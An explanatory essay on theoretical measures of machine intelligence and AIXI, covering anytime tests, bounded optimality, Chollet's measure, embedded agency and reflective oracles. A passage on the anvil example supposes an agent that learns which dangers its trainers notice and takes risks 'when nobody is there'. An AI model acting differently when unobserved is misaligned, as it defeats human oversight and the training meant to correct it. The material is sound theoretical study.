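Their alternative, the anytime intelligence test, uses only environments that meet two conditions. A random agent must average 0 reward in each environment, whereas the AIQ guarantees this only for mirrored pairs. An agent must also always be able to affect its future rewards within a fixed number of actions. This makes each run more informative, but it excludes inescapable traps, so the test can't measure whether an agent would avoid them.

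The test also adapts its difficulty, because the tester may not know whether the subject is an ape, a person or a program that acts a million times a second. It starts with the simplest environments and a time limit of one microsecond. The limit grows by half after each environment, so it passes one second after 35 environments. The test also multiplies the complexity level by 1 + r/2, where r is the agent's average reward, between −1 and 1. An agent at level 10 moves up to 13 after a reward of 0.6, or down to 8 after a reward of −0.4. Complexity is the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time. This measure is computable when the number of rounds is limited.

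The final score is the average reward over all the environments. Better agents get harder tasks, but averages are still largely comparable because an agent's rewards determine its level. Twenty rewards of 0.3 raise the level from 1 to about 16, while twenty rewards of 0.1 raise it only to 2.7, so two agents with the same average over the same number of environments will usually have reached similar levels. This score gives complex environments much more influence than the Legg-Hutter score does, so the two could rank agents differently even with perfect sampling.

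A time limit would let an agent cheat by acting at random until it got lucky, then stopping to protect its average. The test therefore counts fewer rewards the longer the agent stays idle. For example, if an agent makes ten moves in ten seconds and then waits, only its first reward counts after 100 seconds, and soon after that none do.

### People against Q-learning

An absolute scale should be able to compare people with machines. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried this in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, using a simplified version of the test that did not adapt to the subject. Twenty students and staff from a university department played seven games each, moving among three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, followed a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards behind them. Players saw only neutral symbols and had to work out which character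 was which. A Q-learning agent played the same games.

People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only twenty people, the data are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. The comparison also favoured the algorithm, because the researchers had chosen its settings by trying each of 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps. That amounts to four billion steps of practice on similar games, whereas each person had 350 steps in total.

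Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. Legg and Veness suspected that the games' simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. Both explanations are plausible, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues were judging their test by their prior opinion of the agents, which an absolute measure was supposed to replace. The AIQ's designers did the same when they counted it in the AIQ's favour that it ranked agents in the expected order.

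A companion study by Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, used the same kind of games but ran for 10,000 steps. In one game with eight cells, a random agent averaged 0, an agent that followed Good when it was in an adjacent cell averaged about 0.5, Q-learning averaged about 0.625, and an agent that could foresee Good's next move reached 0.83. Over 300 games, Q-learning's score fell as the games became more complex, while the other three agents' scores hardly changed. The complexity measure therefore captures something that makes these games harder to learn, but it barely affects an agent that already knows which character to follow, because that agent has much less to learn.

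### Sampling games

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed sampling from games instead of all programs, because hardly any random programs in a general programming language would be games in a meaningful sense. A game description language, which specifies the rules, players and scoring, would produce more tasks that reward skill. Games that have short descriptions and run quickly would be sampled most often.

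They would also let the agent divide its time into practice and assessment. Rewards during practice don't count, and the agent decides when to make its single switch to assessment. An agent that learns by trial and error can explore without losing points, while one that reasons from the start can skip practice. In the AIQ, every reward counts from the first round, which penalises slow learners such as MC-AIXI-CTW in short episodes. The two designs could therefore rank agents differently even on the same programs.

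One objection is that many random games will be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues reply, correctly, that such games give all reasonable agents the same result and so cannot change their ranking. But because of them, the tester needs more games to detect a difference between two agents, roughly ten times as many if only one game in ten separates them.

Choosing a game language is still choosing a reference machine. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of the Stanford General Game Playing Competition but six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. If two pages hold 100 lines and each line takes only ten bits, tic-tac-toe is 2^940 times as likely to be sampled from Ludi as from the Stanford language. Schaul and colleagues accept that every such language favours some kinds of games, and suggest holding several competitions with different languages.

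## Whether being closer to the ideal makes an agent better

Treating AIXI as the goal of AI development assumes that a system gets better as it gets closer to AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* places human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum, with AIXI at the end. If closeness means a higher Legg-Hutter score, the assumption is true by definition. But developers cannot calculate that score. They can only make a system's design more like AIXI's, for example by making it plan further ahead, and these changes do not always improve the system.

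### What a fair comparison holds fixed

AIXI starts with only its prior, whereas a language model may have trained on trillions of words before anyone tests it. Giving both the same test would mostly measure the effect of that training. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with its training method. Both should start untrained, and the evaluator should count all the reward they collect from then on, early mistakes included. To compare AIXI with a finished model instead, the evaluator must first give AIXI the model's training data.

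It is not obvious how AIXI could learn from web pages, because its history consists of actions, observations and rewards, and a web page supplies only observations. Somebody has to choose which actions and rewards go with the text, and what AIXI learns might depend on that choice.

Even in a fair comparison, a specialist can beat a general learner on a narrow benchmark. Suppose a game has eight levers and lasts 100 rounds. Lever 3 gives a reward of 1 every time, and the others give nothing. The specialist always pulls lever 3, while the general learner tries the levers in random order until one gives a reward, which wastes 3.5 rounds on average.

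| Games in the benchmark | Specialist's average total | General learner's average total |
|---|---|---|
| Lever 3 always pays | 100 | 96.5 |
| Each lever pays in an eighth of the games | 12.5 | 96.5 |

The specialist leads only if lever 3 pays in more than 96.5% of the games. Even then, it loses its lead if the learner's training data included many games in which lever 3 paid, because the learner will then try that lever first.

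Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI, given all the training data, is guaranteed to eventually overtake any more specialised algorithm as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable tasks. The guarantee holds only if the weights of the tasks approach those in AIXI's prior, which adding tasks does not by itself ensure. For any finite benchmark, some agent designed for exactly those tasks does at least as well as AIXI.

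### A better planner with a wrong model

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict, and Genewein and colleagues write that the AIXI "recipe" would suggest adding explicit planning and decision-making. The inference is that a model designed more like AIXI will perform better. This is reasonable if the model's predictions are good enough, but a simple example shows how it can fail.

An agent can press a button for a safe reward of 0.5, or open a door that gives nothing now and an unknown reward at the next step. A one-step planner compares only the immediate rewards, 0.5 and 0, and presses the button. A two-step planner also counts the next reward, which its model wrongly predicts will be 0.9, so it opens the door and gets 0.1. The two-step planner is closer to AIXI because it plans further ahead, but it earns a fifth as much as the one-step planner.

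Now suppose that the door hides 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. A correct model always predicts which value it hides, and a wrong model always predicts the other value.

| | Average reward with the correct model | Average reward with the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| One-step planner | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-step planner | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The extra planning step adds 0.2 if the model is correct and subtracts 0.2 if it is wrong, so a developer who can improve only the planner should do so only if the model is right more than half the time.

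More search can make an agent do worse, because a planner chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose that every risky plan is really worth 0.3 but the model mistakenly rates one in twenty at 0.9. A planner that considers five such plans chooses an overrated one 23% of the time and earns 0.45 on average, against 0.5 for the safe button. With fifty plans, it chooses an overrated one 92% of the time and earns 0.32. Real agents don't necessarily have this problem. For example, more search raised MC-AIXI-CTW's scores on sampled programs.

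### The theory of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster studied the general form of this problem in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They considered an optimum that requires several conditions at once, such as particular ratios between quantities. If one condition cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be the best course, even though it is still possible.

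*What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust, 2024) gives an example with apples, bananas and cherries. Each fruit is worth more in combination with the others, and a constraint limits the amounts a person can have. The highest possible welfare is 1.218, which requires two particular ratios to hold. If a second constraint rules out one of these ratios, the best remaining choice gives a welfare of 1.108 and departs from the other ratio too.

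The result depends on the fruits affecting each other's value. Hammerton and Patra make the same point with medicines in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes should use the ankle rub even if the pharmacy has run out of eye drops. But if one pill treats a heart condition and another treats the first pill's severe side effects, taking only one of them may be a bad idea. Planning and modelling are more like the pills, because the value of looking further ahead depends on how accurately the agent's model predicts that far ahead.

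Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, describes when getting as close as possible to the ideal remains the best policy. Each feature must contribute its value independently of the others, and more of it must always be better. A developer could therefore defend "closer is better" for some features of AIXI by showing that they meet these conditions, but planning depth does not meet them.

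Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem shows only that reasoning from approximation can fail, but Hammerton and Patra complain that philosophers cite it against all such reasoning. The theorem also requires quantities that vary smoothly, whereas an agent plans ahead in whole steps. The planner example is therefore only an analogy to the theorem, and the example's conclusion follows from its own arithmetic.

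### When approximating an ideal pays

Philosophers face a similar question about human rationality. According to standard theories, a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, a property called coherence. Nobody is coherent across all their beliefs. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) asks why people should still try to get closer to coherence.

Suppose Joshua is 20% confident that a coin will land heads and 20% confident that it will land tails. He considers 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and the same for tails. If someone buys both tickets from him, he receives 40 cents and must pay $1 however the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

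| Confidence in heads and in tails | Joshua's certain loss | Squared error of his beliefs, whichever side lands |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each | $0.60 | 0.68 |
| 30% each | $0.40 | 0.58 |
| 50% each | none | 0.50 |

Every step towards coherence reduces both the loss and the error, so Joshua benefits even if he stops halfway. Staffel generalises this by starting with the value that makes the ideal worth having, such as accuracy, and working out how it can come in degrees. She then chooses a measure of distance on which moving closer to the ideal brings more of that value. She shows that for any incoherent set of beliefs, some measure of distance allows a series of steps that improve accuracy in every possible case and also reduce exposure to Dutch books.

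The choice of path matters as well as the distance. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, supposes that Joshua knows the coin has a 20% chance of heads. Someone offers him a choice between two gambles:

- F pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, for a true expected payoff of 3.8.
- G costs 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails, for a true expected payoff of 4.6.

If Joshua acts on his 20% confidence in heads, he correctly chooses G. As he moves towards 50% for each side, he becomes more coherent, but once his confidence in heads passes a third, he switches to F. He should instead keep his 20% for heads and raise his confidence in tails to 80%. Konek concludes that exposure to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action, and proposes measuring the quality of the resulting decisions instead. He argues that Staffel's strategy still works with that change,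 provided the measures of accuracy and decision quality are similar enough.

*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (Babic, 2020) argues that when an incoherent person updates by the usual Bayesian rule, their new beliefs can be less coherent than their old ones, depending on which data they happen to receive. Being close to the ideal at one time therefore does not guarantee being close to it later.

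For prediction, log loss is the kind of measure Staffel asks for. If data come from the ideal predictor's own mixture of sources, reducing a system's expected excess loss over the ideal by one bit also reduces its expected total loss by one bit. For agents, narrowing the gap in Legg-Hutter score trivially raises the score, but nobody can calculate the gap. A useful measure of distance from the ideal would be one that developers can calculate and that reliably falls as reward rises, and counting the features a system shares with AIXI does not provide one.

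### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different yardstick in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Instead of asking what an agent would do with unlimited computation, they ask which program does best on the computer it actually has:

best program = argmax(p) V(p, M, E), over all programs p that machine M can run,

where V is the expected value that p achieves on M in the environments E. A program that attains this maximum is bounded optimal. V depends on the behaviour of the whole program, including the time it spends thinking, so the interaction between planning and modelling is already part of the result. In the door example with a wrong model, the one-step planner simply wins.

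Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with an automated mail sorter. In a version with invented numbers, a letter arrives every two seconds. A quick rule takes one second per letter and is right 80% of the time, while a careful search takes ten seconds and is right 95% of the time. The search can handle only one letter in five, so it sorts 19% of all the mail correctly, compared with 80% for the quick rule. On a computer ten times as fast, the search takes one second per letter and becomes the better program. AIXI is the same ideal in both cases, so it does not reflect the change in which program is best.

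Exact bounded optimality is sensitive to small details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has it if some fixed increase in the computer's speed would let it match the best program for the original computer on all sufficiently complex problems. Programs can meet this looser standard even when the deadline is unknown. The program runs its decision procedure with a limit of one second, then again with two, four, eight and so on. If the deadline comes after 14.9 seconds, the longest completed run is the four-second one. The longest completed run always has more than a quarter of the time available, so a computer four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

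Bounded optimality has difficulties of its own:

- **Finding the best program.** There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, and testing them all is impossible. Russell and Subramanian could construct optimal agents only for simple machines and restricted kinds of task. For a large neural network, nobody knows how far its program is from the best one for its hardware.
- **Choosing the environments.** The best program depends on E. An evaluator who weights environments by program length again has to choose a reference machine.
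- **Thinking about how much to think.** *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes a regress: once a model of decision-making includes the agent's limits, deciding how long to deliberate becomes another decision that needs deliberation. Bounded optimality avoids the regress for the agent by judging only the finished program. But it passes the problem to the designer, who has to decide how long to search for a better program.

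An evaluator can rank two existing programs on the same hardware without finding the optimum, and a ranking is often all that a buyer or regulator needs. But the ranking may have little to do with intelligence. For example, if a mail sorter handles only 500 known addresses, its best program could be a table that lists the right bin for each.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet makes this objection to tests of skill in general. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He also rejects the aim of a universal score, pointing out that human intelligence is itself adapted to a limited range of tasks that matter to people.

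For a system that reaches a required level of skill at one task, Chollet's measure is roughly

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not reveal. Priors are the share the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, and scores 2. The other has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, and scores 0.5. The full measure averages these scores over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

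Dividing by experience, like giving AIXI a model's training data, stops a system from getting credit for having seen more. But Chollet defines his quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so they are uncomputable and depend on a reference machine, just like the Legg-Hutter score. The formula also doesn't account for computation, so an agent that learned from very little data by running for a billion years would score well.

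Chollet's practical test, ARC, replaces the formula with puzzles meant to need little prior knowledge. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, the system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored below 1%. Current models may score differently. Even with a perfect score, calculating the denominator of Chollet's formula would require measuring how much relevant knowledge the model brought from its training.

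### The weight of very simple environments

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* makes a more specific objection than Chollet's complaint about scope, which is that the simplest environments almost completely determine an agent's Legg-Hutter score. If describing a job takes 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of code, its weight in the score is about 10^(−3,010). Going from total failure to perfection at that job adds less to the score than improving by a millionth in a single 20-bit game, which adds about 10^(−12). An agent can therefore move closer to AIXI's score while getting worse at everything people would use it for.

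Complex environments have more weight as a group than their individual weights suggest, because each extra bit halves the weight of a program but doubles the number of possible programs. How much more depends on the machine. If programs start with their own length, written in a common code, the total weight of all n-bit programs falls roughly as 1/n². Programs longer than 100 bits then have about 0.6% of the weight, and many of them are needlessly long programs for simple environments. So the objection still holds, at least on machines like this one.

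*Intelligence via ultrafilters* explores a way to stop a few environments from dominating through their weights. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. With finitely many voters, Kenneth Arrow's theorem implies that any rule meeting certain fairness conditions lets a single environment decide every comparison. With infinitely many, some rules avoid this problem, but they need a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that provably nobody can write down explicitly. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents differently, so the method replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter.

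Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", either with a hard restriction, which excludes all other tasks, or a soft one, which only makes them less likely. They warn that the hard version would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. AIXI would still spend time on possibilities the test excludes, so an agent with a narrower prior could beat it. Narrowing AIXI's prior in the same way would restore its top score, but AIXI would then have no hypothesis for any task the designers failed to foresee.

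A soft restriction keeps every hypothesis. For example, an evaluator could give 99% of the weight to a collection of human tasks and spread the remaining 1% according to the original prior. No environment's weight would then fall by more than a factor of 100, which adds at most about 6.6 bits to the bound on a predictor's total log loss. The harm to an agent has no such limit, because a dogmatic prior that reduces weights by a similar factor can ruin its behaviour. The evaluator would therefore have to check that the chosen tasks do not lead the agent to avoid useful exploration.

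The soft version answers the objection about simple environments and makes the score far more relevant to real systems. It also lets the people who choose the collection largely decide the ranking. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the Legg-Hutter score literally. Their working definition of superintelligence is instead a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of human experts working together on a problem for ten years.

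## Agents that are part of the world they act in

AIXI is defined as an agent outside its environment. It sends actions and receives observations and rewards, but nothing in the environment can damage it, read its code or run a copy of it. Real AI systems are embedded agents. They run on computers inside the world, so other parts of the world can damage them, read their code or copy them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that an agent should model itself as part of its world, following Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 work on "embedded agency". If AIXI cannot model itself this way, it may be the wrong standard for machines that have to.

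### Two assumptions in AIXI's definition

The AIXI formula takes a maximum over the agent's actions in every future cycle, so it assumes that the agent will keep choosing actions by the same formula whatever happens. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

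AIXI also assumes that its environment is easier to compute than AIXI itself. Every hypothesis in the universal prior is a program, and no program can compute AIXI, so the prior excludes any world that contains AIXI's own computer or an equally powerful rival. Realizability fails in such a world. AIXItl limits the computation but has the same problem, because it runs up to 2^l programs for t steps each and is therefore too slow to be one of the programs it considers.

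Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* concludes that Solomonoff induction is not a viable foundation for AI. He objects to the barrier between agent and world, which a faster computer would not remove. Without realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the predictor's hypotheses, Solomonoff induction's predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth. The loss of that guarantee matters more in some cases than in others. But the log-loss bound against computable predictors still holds on any data, including data from a world that contains the predictor.

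### The anvil

The best-known example is a robot that runs AIXI on an onboard computer and considers dropping an anvil on that computer. Bensinger argues that AIXI could not understand what it would lose. It could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory chips, but it would still assume that its memories will be undamaged when it chooses future actions. If it knew about its camera, it might also expect to see better after removing the lens.

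One reply is that AIXI only needs to predict observations and rewards. A hypothesis could simulate the physics of the room and output whatever the robot's camera and reward chip would register. Once the simulated anvil falls, the camera shows black and the reward is 0 forever. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight. AIXI would wrongly assume it could still choose actions after that, but since none of them would earn any reward, it would have a good reason to leave the anvil alone.

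Bensinger accepts that such hypotheses exist but doubts that AIXI would give them enough weight. In the robot's experience, every run of zeros has ended and every punishment has stopped, so the simplest program that fits may be one in which rewards resume after the anvil. If a program needs 12 extra bits to make an exception for anvils, AIXI starts with odds of about 4,000 to 1 against it. A program that simulates physics needs no exception, because the robot's destruction follows from laws the program already uses. Whether AIXI drops the anvil therefore depends on what it has seen. A robot that had watched other machines break might well predict the result, but one that had only ever seen an empty laboratory probably would not.

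The dialogue's fictional defender of AIXI suggests teaching the robot to avoid the anvil by lowering its reward whenever it lifts one. Bensinger objects that the robot would learn which dangers its trainers notice rather than which are real. It would also learn that punishment comes only when a hand is near the reward button, so it would have a reason to try the cliff edge when nobody is there. These weaknesses are real, but they come from teaching by reward. Any learner, including a child, can walk into a danger it has never met. AIXI is at least easier to keep safe than BayesExp and similar agents, because it explores only when its own prior favours it.

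### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed that AIXI's existing mathematics can represent death. Because some programs stop producing output, the universal prior's probabilities can sum to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. If a hypothesis gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent receives no observation and can take no further action.

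They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward treats this exactly like entering a state where the reward is always 0. AIXI can therefore account for death without an explicit concept of it. This answers the claim that AIXI's hypotheses leave out death, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about how much weight AIXI would give it.

The value of death stays fixed at 0 even if a designer shifts all the other rewards. If a safe action gives a reward of 0.3 in every round, an agent that knows its environment prefers it to a fatal action. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the safe action gives −0.7 and death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses death. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a shift does not change behaviour. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself once it becomes capable enough, but they concede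 that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

Surviving can also mislead AIXI. Suppose that one hypothesis gives the agent a 10% chance of dying in every round, and that a safe hypothesis makes the same predictions without the risk. Each round the agent survives multiplies the odds on the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 50 rounds, even odds have fallen to about 1 to 194, although the risky hypothesis may be true. Only the agent's death could raise the odds, and the agent would learn nothing from it. If the agent is a robot, having seen other robots die would help only for a while. The safe hypothesis would then have to include an exception for this one robot, but if the exception adds 20 bits to the hypothesis's length, 132 rounds of survival cancel that penalty.

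Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death from the actions it actually takes shrinks to zero. This does not make an agent that avoids danger reckless. If jumping off a cliff is fatal and standing back is safe, an agent that never jumps gets no evidence that jumping is harmless, so it becomes sure that it will live forever without concluding that it would survive a jump.

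### When the agent's code matters

AIXI controls only its actions, so critics have devised games whose outcome also depends on other facts about the agent. In one, a robot holds goods worth $1 and a trader holds goods worth $100. The trader will swap only if it reads the first eight cells of the robot's memory and finds a short program there that is guaranteed to hand over the robot's goods. A small fixed program wins this game. AIXItl running on the robot's computer never wins, however often it plays, because it can choose its outputs but cannot replace its own code.

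In a second game, which doesn't require anyone to read code, each player gets 2 if both cooperate. The robot can instead exploit its partner, getting 3 while the partner gets 0, but working out how takes a long calculation that heats the robot's processor. The partner can feel the heat and defects whenever the robot is hot, which leaves both with 1. A robot whose program cooperates without calculating gets 2, but one running AIXItl gets 1 because AIXItl works through a vast number of programs before every move, which keeps the processor hot.

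One can always design an environment to punish a particular agent, as buddy environments do. These games are fairer because they punish any program that cannot rewrite itself or stop calculating. The heat game also reveals a gap in the Legg-Hutter score. Two programs can both cooperate in every round, but one earns 1 because it does a long calculation first, while the other earns 2 because it cooperates at once. The Legg-Hutter score depends only on an agent's policy, and these programs have the same policy, so they get the same score.

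AIXI's defenders can reply that many changes to an agent's hardware can be treated as features of an ordinary environment. If a technician rewires the robot so that from round 718 the command for the left arm moves the right arm, some program describes a world with that change, and AIXI can learn it. If an operation makes the robot ignore AIXI's commands, the result is equivalent to an environment that does not depend on its input. AIXI also needs no upgrades, because it already has unlimited computation. These replies defend AIXI well as a definition, but they do not help AIXItl in the heat game, where it cannot reduce its calculation however much it learns about its partner.

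### Copies and rivals

If two AIXIs meet, neither has a true hypothesis about the other. Bensinger adds that neither could learn about itself by watching the other, whereas people who see what a drug does to someone else draw conclusions about what it would do to them.

Adding hypotheses does not easily solve this. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then to defect forever. The best reply is always a policy of the same kind, so each player's real policy is among the other's hypotheses. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the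 opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the hypotheses. Adding that reply changes the players' beliefs, which can change the best reply again.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy. For more than twenty years, researchers could meet the grain-of-truth condition only for small collections of policies.

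### Joint AIXI

The most direct fix is to let AIXI treat its own actions as something the world produces. Wyeth and Hutter's version, joint AIXI, applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, instead of to environments that take the actions as input. The agent's actions then become evidence about which program is running the world. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail.

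Wyeth and Hutter studied an environment that echoes back the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI has the echo among its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to a whole sequence of correct echoes never falls below a fixed positive number, whatever the actions are. For joint AIXI, some sequence of actions makes that probability fall to zero, so its total log loss grows without bound even though the rule is trivial. This can happen because a program gains weight by predicting the actions well, even if it is wrong about the echoes.

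A small correction called normalisation changes the result. Suppose joint AIXI gives the correct echo a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.001, leaving 0.299 unassigned. Dividing both probabilities by their total raises that of the correct echo to 0.9986. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalisation, the probability of the correct response tends to 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps responding, whatever the actions are.

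The two results imply that, in the echo environment, uncorrected joint AIXI loses probability to the sequence ending, not to the wrong echo. If missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, as Martin and colleagues propose, the agent repeatedly comes to believe that it may be about to die, although nothing in this environment can kill it.

Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave if someone deployed it. The failure requires an adversary to choose a sequence of actions that no program could produce. A deployed agent chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. The positive result gives no rate of learning, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to noisy environments, though they leave the question open. An agent can also make accurate predictions about the actions it takes without taking good ones, as AIXI did when it pressed its button for 0.5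 forever.

### Reflective oracles

Another repair gives all agents and environments access to the same reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. Given a program, an input and a number p, the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 on that input with a probability greater than p. The program may consult the oracle, even about its own output.

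A program could use the oracle to find out whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the less likely one. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so a reflective oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random, with equal chances. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the true probability equals p, and in that case the definition allows any answer.

An agent can use the oracle to work out how likely a rival is to make a certain move. It first checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the uncertainty each time. It never has to simulate a rival that is simulating it.

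Leike and colleagues define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the programs that can query the oracle. Such a program can also compute the weighted average of these hypotheses and choose the best action. Suppose one action is worth 0.6 and another 0.4. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If it is, the agent takes the first action. Ties make exact AIXI harder to compute, but they are not a problem here. When the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, and either answer from the oracle leads to an equally good action. The complete agent is therefore one of the programs it considers, and so are other agents of the same kind.

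The oracle is limit computable. A search program can give provisional answers to the first k questions, run the programs they are about for k steps to look for contradictions, and revise earlier answers when it gets stuck. Every answer eventually stops changing, though nobody can tell when it has. This puts reflective AIXI on rung 2 of the ladder of uncomputability, while exact AIXI may need rung 3. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach.

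The repair also requires another arbitrary choice, because different reflective oracles can give different answers. If a program outputs whatever the oracle predicts it will output, then "1" and "0" are both correct predictions. An evaluator has to choose an oracle as well as a reference machine, and all the agents must use the same oracle. The oracle also assigns any missing probability to real observations, so reflective AIXI cannot represent death as missing probability. A designer has to add an explicit death state and choose its reward.

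### Several ideal agents

Reflective oracles allowed researchers to apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to a class that includes every computable policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* completes the proof for Bayesian players who know the game. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mostly about the next round come to choose each side about half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium.

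If the players don't know which game they are playing, a dogmatic prior can still keep them from improving their play. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins 2/3 of the rounds, while the other always plays heads and wins 1/3. Either could win every round by adjusting to the other, but their priors make them expect disaster if they change. Players who use Thompson sampling avoid this. The probability that they play close to the best reply to each other tends to 1, even if they did not know at first that they had an opponent. Leike warns that this does not mean they will cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since permanent defection is an equilibrium too.

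*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* changes what counts as a good reply. Its agents, like joint AIXI, predict their own actions along with everything else. Their hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. The paper replaces the reflective oracle with a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can consistently describe universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

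The consequences are clearest when an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Reflective AIXI predicts the copy's move and then treats that move as fixed. Defecting then earns 1 more point whatever the copy does, so both defect and get 1 point each. An agent of the new kind treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. If the two always choose alike, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, so it cooperates. With a less similar partner, cooperating is better as long as the chance that both make the same choice is above 3/4.

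Philosophers disagree about whether causal or evidential decision theory is rational. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and an agent's choice does not change its copy's choice. Evidential decision theory, which the new agents follow, also counts what an action reveals. The paper's main argument for evidential decision theory comes from the universal prior. Suppose an agent's policy and its environment each take 1,000 bits to describe, but the environment contains a copy of the agent, so one program can describe both in 1,050 bits. The prior then gives this universe roughly 2^950 times as much weight as it would if it treated agent and environment as independent. Some link of this kind exists on every reference machine, and there is no limit to how strong it can be.

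That result is a reason to expect similar agents to behave alike, but a causal decision theorist can accept the prediction and still defect. The convergence theorem also guarantees only that the agents end up close to policies that are best according to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar they are to others. They approach an equilibrium that reflects the true similarities only if further conditions hold.

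### Whether the repaired ideals are better yardsticks

For tests with several agents, the repaired ideals are better standards than AIXI because they define good play against an equal, though not uniquely. In the game against a copy, one ideal earns 1 and the other earns 2, although both have unlimited computation. An evaluator must therefore choose a decision theory before measuring how far a system's play is from the ideal. This choice matters in practice if the players are copies of one language model.

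The repaired ideals account for the limits of real hardware no better than AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI's serious remaining limitation is that it assumes unlimited computation, which leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring propose a more radical model in which the agent is a collection of bits in the environment's memory, and anything can overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this model assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

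Bounded optimality handles the heat game more simply, because it scores a program running on a particular machine. If the environment reacts to the machine's temperature, a program that keeps the machine cool scores higher.

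## Safety arguments that start from ideal agents

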